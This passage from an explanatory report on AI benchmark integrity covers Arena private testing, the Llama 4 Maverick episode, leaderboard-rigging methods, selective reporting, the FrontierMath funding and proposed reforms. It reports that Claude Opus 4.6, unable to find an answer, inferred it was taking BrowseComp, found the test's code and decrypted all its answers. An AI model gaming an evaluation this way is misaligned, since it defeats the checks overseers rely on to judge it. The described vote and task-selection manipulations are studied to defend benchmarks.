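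Finally, LMArena objected that the experiment tested models on ArenaHard, not on Arena itself. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. The objection is correct, and the "112%" improvement in the paper's abstract is not a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation came from models in general, and it might not hold for a model trained on Arena-style data. The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena, but it doesn't measure by how much.

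The central findings still hold after the reply. A few companies tested many private variants and chose which one to release, and they received far more data than others. In The Decoder, the operators defended even the tuning, saying that if testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether such tuning is positive depends on how well a quick vote between two answers reflects what people need from a model.

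### The two Mavericks

When Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it said that Llama 4 Maverick offered a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, 2025). (Elo is the chess rating system that Arena first used, and people still call its scores by that name.) The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that this experimental version took second place after Meta had tested 27 private variants.

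The downloadable Maverick was different from the experimental model on the leaderboard. On 8 April the operators publicly released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They added the downloadable Maverick to the site, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

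Maverick's fall of 30 places was less dramatic than it sounds, because many models in that part of the table had nearly the same score. The Decoder noted that older Qwen models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a reason to doubt the ranking as well as Maverick. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the downloadable model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, based on many benchmarks, which is respectable but well short of second place.

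Luck can't account for much of the difference. The highest-scoring of 50 identical copies would gain only about 14 points after 3,000 votes, and would soon lose most of that as new votes came in. Meta had tuned one version for Arena's voters, and it was good at winning their votes. But anyone who chose Maverick for its rank got a model that Meta had not tuned this way. The announcement included the words "experimental chat version", but few readers could have inferred from them that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

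### Arena's current rules

The operators have since changed several rules. Under a policy published in May 2025, a score would be labeled "provisional" if the model's developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). A broader rule followed in September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Any model tested anonymously before its release now gets a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes, but the rule doesn't specify how many.

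The Llama 4 episode also seems to have influenced Arena's rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, allows a company to have a model listed shortly before its general release if the company confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

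Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows selection, since a company may test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and to limit the number of variants, such as to three at a time, but Arena did neither. It also still shares conversations from these tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

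Since July 2025, Arena has also given more weight to battles between rarely shown models when it calculates ratings. This offsets the effect of uneven sampling on the ratings but doesn't change who gets the data. It also widened the margins of error, so more models now tie. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

In May 2026 Arena's operators found that visitors in one type of battle favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. The operators now estimate both effects and subtract them from the ratings, but they can only correct for biases they know about. If a company finds a writing style that visitors like and Arena doesn't adjust for, its model will keep the advantage.

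### Moving the votes themselves

A company could also try to influence the votes directly, and small changes are sometimes enough. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes could change which models rank at the top, both on Chatbot Arena and on similar sites for web design, search and images. It cites an experiment by Min and colleagues in which adding a few hundred dishonest votes to 1.7 million real ones significantly changed the top ranks. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, since other researchers have shown that an attacker can often tell which model wrote an answer.

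*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to exploit a ranking that uses the Bradley-Terry model. An attacker can vote dishonestly, including in battles that don't involve their own model. They can also send prompts on subjects where their own model is strong and then vote honestly, or add irrelevant models to the leaderboard.

Suppose A and B each win half of their battles against each other, so they have the same rating. A's maker then adds a weak model, C, that loses to A 80% of the time but to B only 60% of the time. If each pair meets equally often, the best-fitting ratings now put A nearly 50 points above B, even though neither model has changed and they still split their battles evenly. The formula gives each model a single rating for all opponents, so A's better record against C counts as evidence that A is better in general.

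Fleisig and colleagues tested such strategies on public leaderboard data and did not accuse any company of using them. Arena's defences include limits on the number of votes from one internet address and, since September 2025, a filter that removes people with statistically odd voting patterns. Neither would obviously catch a volunteer who sincerely prefers one company's answers and keeps asking about that company's best subject.

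### How many tasks to the top?

If a leaderboard with answer keys combines many tasks into one ranking, a developer can also reach first place by training on only some of them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks would be enough. They treat the ranking as an election in which each task is a voter and each model is a candidate. Training on a task's test items is then like bribing a voter to rank the developer's model first and leave the other candidates in the same order.

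When a leaderboard ranks models by average score, a model can take the lead by memorising the answers to only some of the subjects. Suppose a model averages 70% over the 57 subjects of MMLU and the leader averages 80%. To catch up, the model needs 57 × 10 = 570 more percentage points, summed across subjects. If it scores 40% on each of its ten weakest subjects, memorising the answers to all ten adds 10 × 60 = 600 points, which puts it ahead.

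Gordienko and colleagues made this calculation for every model in two sets of published results, using four ways of combining the tasks. One set had 22 models on MMLU, and the other had 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how many tasks the median model would have to train on to reach first place.

| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
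|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate (share of models matched or beaten on each task) | 44.5 | 22 |

Average win rate is the hardest scoring method to rig on both benchmarks, because a model gains nothing more from a task once it ranks first on it and so has to overtake its rivals on many more tasks. With average scores, if a model goes from 40% to 100% on a subject, the full 60-point gain counts toward its average, even if 85% would already have been the best score on that subject.

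These numbers are for the median model, which starts well behind the leader. Some strong models would need to train on far fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14% of the models could have taken first place in the average-score ranking by training on five subjects or fewer. That is only three models, though, and on BIG-Bench Hard the share was about 1%. The calculation also understates how hard rigging would be, because it assumes that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never makes the model worse at anything else.

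Switching a leaderboard to win rates would make it harder to rig by training, but adding models would more easily change the rankings. Rankings by average place have the same weakness. Stanford's HELM leaderboard originally used average win rates, but partly because of this weakness, its makers chose average scores for a new version in 2025. Ranking by average score is one of the rules that Gordienko and colleagues found easiest to rig.

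## How does competition between AI companies shape the tests and the reports?

A company that launches a model decides which tests to include in the announcement, whereas the operators of a leaderboard decide which tasks count and apply the same rules to every model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected a year of such announcements to see which tests companies chose.

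### Which tests make the announcement

The collection covers 139 releases in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular, the 2025 edition of AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%.

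We would expect this if companies picked the tests they won. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests and each wins ten. If each company publishes only its ten wins, the two announcements have no tests in common, and each shows its own model ahead on every test, even though all the numbers are true.

The same pattern could also arise without companies hiding bad results. The releases include models that produce images, sound or video, and companies have no reason to give these the same tests as a programming model. The percentages also don't directly measure how easily a reader can compare two models. If two companies highlight ten tests each and share four, then 12 of the 16 different tests (75%) appear in only one announcement, but the four shared tests may be enough for a comparison. Baack and colleagues had only the announcements, and researchers would need the scores that companies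 left out to find out whether they hide bad results.

Baack and colleagues' stronger evidence is that companies label the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's developers describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". They conclude that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Some of these labels are harmless, since programming does take reasoning and "text" may only separate the test from image tests. But a programming test doesn't measure cost, so xAI's label seems to describe the product it was selling more than the test.

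Tests labeled as general can also have narrow content. At least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. One of the five, GPQA-Diamond, covers only chemistry, physics and biology. Another, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of very hard academic questions, 41% of them mathematical.

Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism barely affects a test's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report. The exam was new that year, so its use was probably growing anyway, and the criticism may have slowed that growth but didn't stop it.

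The study covers only one year, so it can't show whether companies have become more selective. One researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories, though the other two reviewed the results. The dataset dates SWE-bench Verified to 2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2024, which distorts the figures on how quickly new tests spread. The study also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which companies usually report safety results. Its finding that none of the 231 benchmarks tested for social bias or resistance to attack therefore applies only to what companies advertise.

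The study therefore shows that companies choose and describe tests very freely. It doesn't show how often they do so to hide a weakness.

### Who writes the tests, and who pays for them

Of the people who wrote these benchmarks, 43.9% were from industry and 39.0% from academia. For benchmarks published in 2025 and used by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. Because these percentages count authors, a test with a hundred authors counts a hundred times as much as a test with one. The 2025 figure may also be high partly because a company can use its own new test in its next announcement, while a university's test takes time to become known. Still, developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten tests of its own.

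Good tests are expensive, which favours companies. Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026) reports an estimate by Nick Heiner, an engineer at the data company Surge AI, for a test of programming agents. A set of 1,000 tasks at 60 hours each takes about 30 years of an engineer's time, which comes to $15 million at $500,000 a year. Heiner expects a third of the tasks to need replacing every year, which would add $5 million annually. Surge AI sells data and so has some reason to stress how expensive good data is, but an ordinary research grant could not cover the work even if the true cost were much lower. At the same rate, even a test with 113 tasks, the size of DeepSWE, would cost about $1.7 million.

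### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, shows what can happen when a company pays for a benchmark. Ars Technica reported that the problems remained unpublished "so that AI companies can't train against it". In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

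OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it. Under its contract with OpenAI, Epoch AI could not disclose this until around the time of the o3 announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and The Decoder reports that they were unaware of OpenAI's role even after the announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. OpenAI's role became widely known in January 2025, when an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong.

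Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set kept back for checking. Epoch AI remained free to test any company's model and publish the results.

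Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, point out that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. In their view, conduct like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That claim is too strong, because nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI said it had not used the data to guide o3's development, and it had received the problems only shortly before the announcement. But outsiders had to take its word. A company can also benefit from such access without training on the problems, for instance by testing several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best.

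The holdout set was supposed to settle such doubts by showing whether a model did much better on problems its maker had seen than on problems it hadn't. But a forum user called bruce pointed out that the holdout set didn't exist yet when Besiroglu cited it as a safeguard. It was also going to have only about 50 problems. For a model that solves 25% of them, the margin of error is 12 percentage points, so the check would have revealed only a large advantage.

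Epoch AI has since started another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of meaningful research problems that nobody has solved (Epoch AI discussed it in an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt). A funder cannot get early access to the solutions because none exist, but it could still learn which problems are on the list and put more effort into those.

### How other evaluators earn their money

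FrontierMath was a commission, but evaluators also earn money from AI companies in other ways. Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, much as credit rating agencies charge the issuers whose bonds they rate. Scale AI, which released SWE-Bench Pro, sells training data as well as evaluations, so a popular new test could bring it customers who want to improve their scores. These arrangements can affect results without anyone falsifying a score. An evaluator may hesitate to drop a test that a big customer does well on, or may announce a correction less prominently than it otherwise would.

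None of the evidence about Arena shows that paying customers get better ratings, and its operators publicly criticised Meta over Llama 4. Its rules on private tests favour large developers, but outsiders can't tell whether commercial interest influenced those rules.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. An evaluator that wants to publish results on launch day, for example, needs the company to provide the model in advance. Esposito and Zhang (2026) write in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that most producers of leading tests have ties of employment, funding or access to the AI systems they evaluate, but they give no count. The speech-recognition contests of the 1980s, which had a government-funded evaluator, avoided most of these problems.

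### Why a good test is hard to sell

Esposito and Zhang use an economic model to explain why private firms would spend too little on good tests. They start with

> score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

"Validity" here means how sharply a test separates the leading AI systems, so it is closer to the opposite of saturation than to construct validity. An item is most informative when the best systems have a moderate chance of getting it right. As AI improves, test makers need harder items, and fewer experts can write them.

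A good test benefits many people who don't pay for it, such as buyers, regulators and rival researchers. Suppose each extra $1 million spent on checking adds less value than the one before, and the test's maker gets a fifth of the value.

| Spending on checking | Value to everyone | Value to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| Second $1 million | $4 million | $0.8 million |
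| Third $1 million | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Fourth $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |

Society as a whole would gain from spending $3 million, but the maker stops after $1 million because the second million would bring it only $0.8 million.

Firms also have an incentive to influence what a test covers. Suppose a test combines programming and writing. Firm A's system scores 90% on programming and 60% on writing, while firm B's scores 70% and 80%. With equal weights, both average 75%. If A persuades the test's makers to give programming 60% of the weight, A gets 78% and B gets 74%, though neither system has changed. Dropping some of the writing items would have the same effect. In the model, A gains more from such influence when outcomes like sales or regulatory approval depend more on the score, and when the makers are easier to persuade.

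Both conclusions follow directly from the assumptions. If a maker gets only part of a test's value but pays the full cost, it will spend too little. The size of the shortfall depends on the maker's share, which Esposito and Zhang list among the questions for future research. The model also includes only one firm's influence at a time. In practice, B would lobby for writing, and the two firms' influence might partly cancel out.

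Esposito and Zhang measured pay, using data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The professionals earned on average about 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for profession, credentials and experience. This supports the assumption that difficult evaluation work is scarce and expensive, although micro1 sells the labour that the paper describes as scarce. The data don't show whether firms underinvest in tests or steer their design.

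### How an average directs a company's effort

Someone who averages the items of a benchmark also decides, perhaps unintentionally, what developers should work on. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a principal-agent model from economics, in which one party sets a reward and another decides how to earn it. A benchmark designer gives each item a weight, and a developer then decides how much to spend on each way of improving its AI.

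Suppose a score weights arithmetic and letter-writing equally, but any given improvement costs four times as much in letter-writing. If costs rise with the square of the improvement, as the basic version of the model assumes, the developer will improve arithmetic four times as much as letter-writing. It will do so even if everyone would rather have better letters, because it is paid only for the score.

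The designer can change this by choosing better weights. For a single item, the best weight in the model is

> weight = value to society × ease / (ease + caution × noise)

Ease is how much the item's score improves for a given cost, caution is how much the developer dislikes risk, and noise is how much the result varies by chance. If an item has a value of 1 and an ease of 4, and caution times noise is 1, its best weight is 0.8. If ease is only 1, the weight falls to 0.5. The designer should give less weight to noisy items because a cautious developer won't spend much on a result that may come down to luck. With no noise, the weight equals the item's value. An ordinary average, which counts every item equally, is therefore best only in special cases, such as when all items have the same value and noise is negligible.

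The model has one designer and one developer, so neither has a competitor. A more serious limitation is that the model assumes society values the item scores themselves. If a developer raises its score by memorising the answers, the increase counts as a real gain, so the model leaves out much of what critics of benchmarks worry about.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated rough versions of the three quantities for a collection of mostly older multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. They based value on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with, and used a language model to match test items to kinds of work. To estimate ease, they compared versions of a small AI model that had received different amounts of training. For noise, they used an even smaller model that its makers had trained several times with different random numbers.

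Haupt and colleagues found that the items rarely involved the activities workers wanted improved, especially in mathematics tests. For half the items, the cheapest way to raise the score was to train the model on example answers. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for a third, and more general training on text for only 14%. They argue that an ordinary average would therefore push developers towards training on examples, though they haven't observed any company doing this. They acknowledge that the AI models they tested are tiny by current standards, and that workers' wishes leave out other reasons to value a skill, such as its use in science.

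### Unsolved mathematics as a benchmark

AI companies have put great effort into mathematics, where success is easy to prove. According to Huxiu, the mathematician Terence Tao told *Nature* in May 2026 that the companies had realised their least ambiguous successes would come from mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medallists say that the companies harm mathematics by using mathematical problems as a benchmark.

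The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The declaration calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If companies produce solutions quickly for their own sake, the pursuit of solutions can displace understanding. This resembles the argument about construct validity, but the medallists worry less about misleading scores than about what the competition does to mathematics.

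They also complain that companies rush to announce results without writing them up properly or crediting earlier work. The company gets publicity immediately, while mathematicians have to check the result, explain it and trace where its ideas came from.

A good open problem is harder to replace than an ordinary benchmark, because a field may take years to find one. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that companies are mining these problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, so he isn't a lifelong opponent of the technology.

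The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September, but some prominent mathematicians disagreed with it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but objects to ranking understanding above problem-solving. Gowers is closer to the mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems than to those who solve problems in order to understand, and thinks the field has benefited from having both. Gowers discloses having free access to some of OpenAI's models but receiving no payment from the company.

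Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), arguing that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, have changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and groups of mathematicians could interpret AI's proofs in the same way. This answers the complaint that AI proofs are hard to follow, but not Tao's point about secrecy, which concerns how people behave before there is a proof.

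Nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians are sharing less or students are learning less. The medallists are experts on how their field works, but they also have a stake in its reputation. Other mathematicians are more concerned about the quality of the evidence. Daniel Spielman of Yale says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that company employees write almost all the papers about using language models in mathematics, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". According to The Next Web, mathematicians told policymakers in an earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration, that the industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do.

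### The argument from power

Branford and Kraft think benchmarks strengthen companies and institutions that are already strong. A record score brings prestige, citations, customers and trust. Competing for records has become so expensive that the rewards go mostly to well-funded laboratories, which then have more influence over what the field works on. Meanwhile, the people who write and label test items often have low and unstable pay.

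They take their framework from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces of oppression": exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. They find all of these except violence in benchmarking. They also use Young's idea of structural injustice, a harm that results from many people's ordinary and defensible choices. A researcher who uses a popular test so that others can compare the results is behaving sensibly, but thousands of such choices can make a flawed test very hard to replace.

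Their evidence for bias includes a study by Kraft and two colleagues of 20 question-answering datasets. Several had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places, and elite Western institutions had made most of the popular ones. A developer that tries to raise its score on such a test improves its model most for the people the test already favours. The law can reinforce this bias, because the EU's AI Act requires evidence of accuracy for high-risk systems, so a biased test could affect which products reach the market.

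The argument is less convincing about small laboratories. Without benchmarks, large companies would still have more computing power and staff, and a small team would find it harder to win over sceptics the way AlexNet's makers did on ImageNet. Branford and Kraft concede that the field has no better alternative yet. Their case is stronger for people who have no model to enter and little say in what the tests contain, such as users whose language or country the popular tests barely cover.

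### Why companies also need accurate tests

A company that believes its own inflated scores may release the wrong version of a model or spend months on a training method that doesn't work. Companies therefore build tests for their own use, and Huxiu describes several. Anthropic uses one set of tasks to find out what its models can't do yet and another to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. When users of its programming tool run into a new kind of failure, Anthropic adds it to the tests. Tencent had 163 of its own specialists judge results on 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had produced each result.

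Companies sometimes also publish evidence that casts doubt on their own models' scores. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified partly because its own model had memorised some of the answers. Anthropic reported a different problem with BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are very hard to find online. On one question, Claude Opus 4.6 searched hundreds of times in 12 languages without success. It then inferred that it might be taking a benchmark, identified which one, found the test's public code and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions. Anthropic would have had no reason to investigate how Claude got its answer if it cared only about the score.

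Even a company with accurate internal tests can use one set of results to improve its model and a more flattering set to sell it. Esposito and Zhang's argument about underinvestment applies mainly to public tests, because a company that keeps a test to itself gets most of the benefit. Competition could therefore produce excellent private tests alongside poor public ones. OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, is partly public. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks and kept the rest secret so that nobody can train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the test.

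Rivals and customers provide another check. Datacurve publicised the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, and researchers from Cohere helped to expose private testing on Chatbot Arena, including tests Meta ran before it launched Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Large customers can run their own tests before they buy, and some of the organisations that Hardy and colleagues interviewed did so.

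Scrutiny by rivals works best when an inflated claim helps one company at the expense of others. Rivals have less reason to expose a fault that raises all their scores, such as the memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified. In the FrontierMath case, the objection came from a contractor who had worked on the benchmark rather than a competitor or customer.

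## Which reforms have been proposed, and what have they changed?

Since 2024, researchers, governments and conferences have proposed more dependable ways to find bad tests than relying on insiders to report them. Advice on building and running benchmarks has spread quickly, especially among government institutes, but there is much less evidence that the benchmarks have improved.

### Checklists for people who build benchmarks

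Bean and colleagues end their review with eight recommendations for making a benchmark valid, each with a short checklist. They apply these to GSM8K as an example.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described the problems and the kind of reasoning they probe | Find out how much of the difficulty is reading and how much is logic |
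| Measure only that phenomenon | Gave their own model a calculator | Let models answer with an expression that the marking program works out |
| Choose representative items | Gave the writers varied starting points and had people check the problems | Include reworded versions of the same questions |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Wrote everything from scratch | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | Took no special precautions | Add a canary string and keep some items secret |
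| Use statistics | Reported several runs with standard deviations | Nothing |
| Analyse the errors | Did not do this | Sort the mistakes by type |
| Justify the test's validity | Compared it with older sets of problems | Explain how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

In the baker problem, for example, a model could answer "4 × 12 − 29 + 15" and leave the arithmetic to the marking program, so a model with the right steps would not lose the point for an arithmetic mistake. A canary string is a unique line of meaningless text in a benchmark's files. AI companies can search their training data for the string and delete any page with it, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on the files. The string protects a test only from companies that look for it, and only if people who copy the questions also copy the string.

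Some of these additions take little work, but finding out how much reading and logic each problem requires would mean annotating all of them. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy the whole checklist, but they ask benchmark makers to include the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any items they skipped.

This system is weak because benchmark makers assess their own work, and readers may find those assessments hard to check. Even Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them judged the same paper, so a ticked box is weak evidence by itself.

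Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed benchmarks as outsiders in an earlier project, *BetterBench* (2024). They drew up 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two team members then examined each of 24 benchmarks and agreed on a score of 0, 5, 10 or 15 for each criterion. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good. GPQA scored 11.0, while MMLU, one of the most widely used tests, came last with 5.5. The companies that launched GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning any difference in quality.

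The benchmarks scored higher on design (10.7) and documentation (10.1) than on implementation (6.1), which includes working code and protection against contamination. They averaged 5.6 for reporting statistical significance and 3.8 for providing a script to replicate the published results.

A benchmark can score well on BetterBench without being valid, because Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity, which would take specialists in each subject to judge. They also gave every criterion the same weight, so listing a contact person counts as much as explaining what the benchmark measures. They admit that a benchmark's makers could raise their score by meeting the easy criteria first, but point out that this would still improve the benchmark. The criterion that domain experts be involved is harder to meet for researchers without money or connections.

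Governments have taken up some of this advice. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) repeats seven of Bean and colleagues' checklist items almost word for word, such as the advice to state what a test covers and acknowledge what it leaves out. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the network and also employed some of the people who worked on the review, which may help explain the overlap.

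The network wrote for people who choose among existing benchmarks, so its guidance can help them avoid a bad test but not build a good one. The network also left out how to interpret results, the step at which people use a grade-school arithmetic score to make a claim about reasoning. Finding out whether benchmark makers have changed their habits would require repeating the review on papers written after the checklist appeared.

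### Publishing every answer

A total score of 85% doesn't show which questions the model got wrong, even though the testers recorded every answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that testers publish those records whenever law and ethics allow. Each record would contain the question, the exact prompt and settings, the model's response and its score. Miller's question-by-question comparison needs these records from two models, and Truong and colleagues' method of finding faulty questions needs them from dozens.

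To show that this is feasible, the researchers, from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and other institutions, built an archive called OpenEval. It has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, all in the same format.

Their most striking example comes from a task in bAbI, an old set of reading puzzles, that is meant to test basic deduction. In a typical item, the model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then has to say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by the pattern of models' results and found that the groups followed the correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models may have been inclined to name certain animals. A model that tends to say "wolf", because people often fear wolves, would do well on one group without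 deducing anything, and the total score would not show this.

The same kind of analysis gave more favorable results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Models differed mainly along four dimensions that looked like types of thinking, such as multi-step calculation, rather than school subjects. This fits its makers' aim of testing reasoning. The researchers treat this finding as tentative because GPT-5 proposed the descriptions of the four dimensions, which they then revised. The item-level data also showed that many MMLU-Pro questions had already become very easy for models released after June 2024.

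Publishing more questions and answers could make contamination worse. The researchers reply that publishing them makes it easier for companies to filter them out of training data and for outsiders to investigate suspicious results. The filtering argument assumes that companies want to filter. The researchers also suggest releasing data after a delay, or only to people whose identity has been checked.

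Another compromise would be to publish only a table of which numbered items each model got right. Readers could then compare two models item by item, and find items that strong models fail more often than weak ones, without seeing the questions. For bAbI, the table would have shown that the items fell into groups but not why.

The responses already exist, so publishing them doesn't require running the tests again. Testers would still have to convert and check the files, and somebody would have to maintain the archive for years. So far, sharing responses is optional. OpenEval has grown partly by converting records that HELM and other projects had already released, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that more testers have started sharing.

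### NIST's advice on running tests and reporting scores

The US standards agency NIST, which ran the speech-recognition contests of the 1980s, is writing voluntary guidance on benchmarks for people who build, buy or test AI. It released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The International Network was still citing the January draft in July.

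Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports much of the draft, including its advice to consider publishing item-level results, to release transcripts of what an agent did and to qualify claims. The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability.

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of 100 office tasks. Agent A succeeds at the same 70 every time, whereas agent B has a 70% chance of success on every task. If both attempt the whole set five times, A completes 70 tasks on all five attempts. B completes about

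> 100 × 0.7⁵ = 17

A and B have identical accuracy scores, but an office could safely give A its 70 tasks and keep the other 30 for people, while it would have to check everything B did.

The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability, by their overall measure, improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They want testers to repeat every task, reword instructions, simulate breakdowns and ask the agent how confident it is. They repeated each task five times, so following their advice could make a test several times more expensive. It would also make faulty answer keys more harmful, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

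In February, NIST published a companion report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. People usually report the two as one number, but two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

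Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are widely used in other sciences but seldom in AI evaluation. This method estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, it often gave smaller margins of error than the usual methods. It also requires more assumptions, and the smaller margins are justified only if those assumptions hold.

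NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes other findings from the method. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about a table of penguins and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Models tended to get a given penguin question consistently right or consistently wrong, but their results on a given logic question varied more between attempts. Repeating each question would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more, while adding new questions would help the penguin score more. NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond bore little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models.

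### Sealed exams

Better statistics can't help if a company has trained its model on the test questions or chosen which results to publish. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose a supervised exam, and have put a prototype, PeerBench, online.

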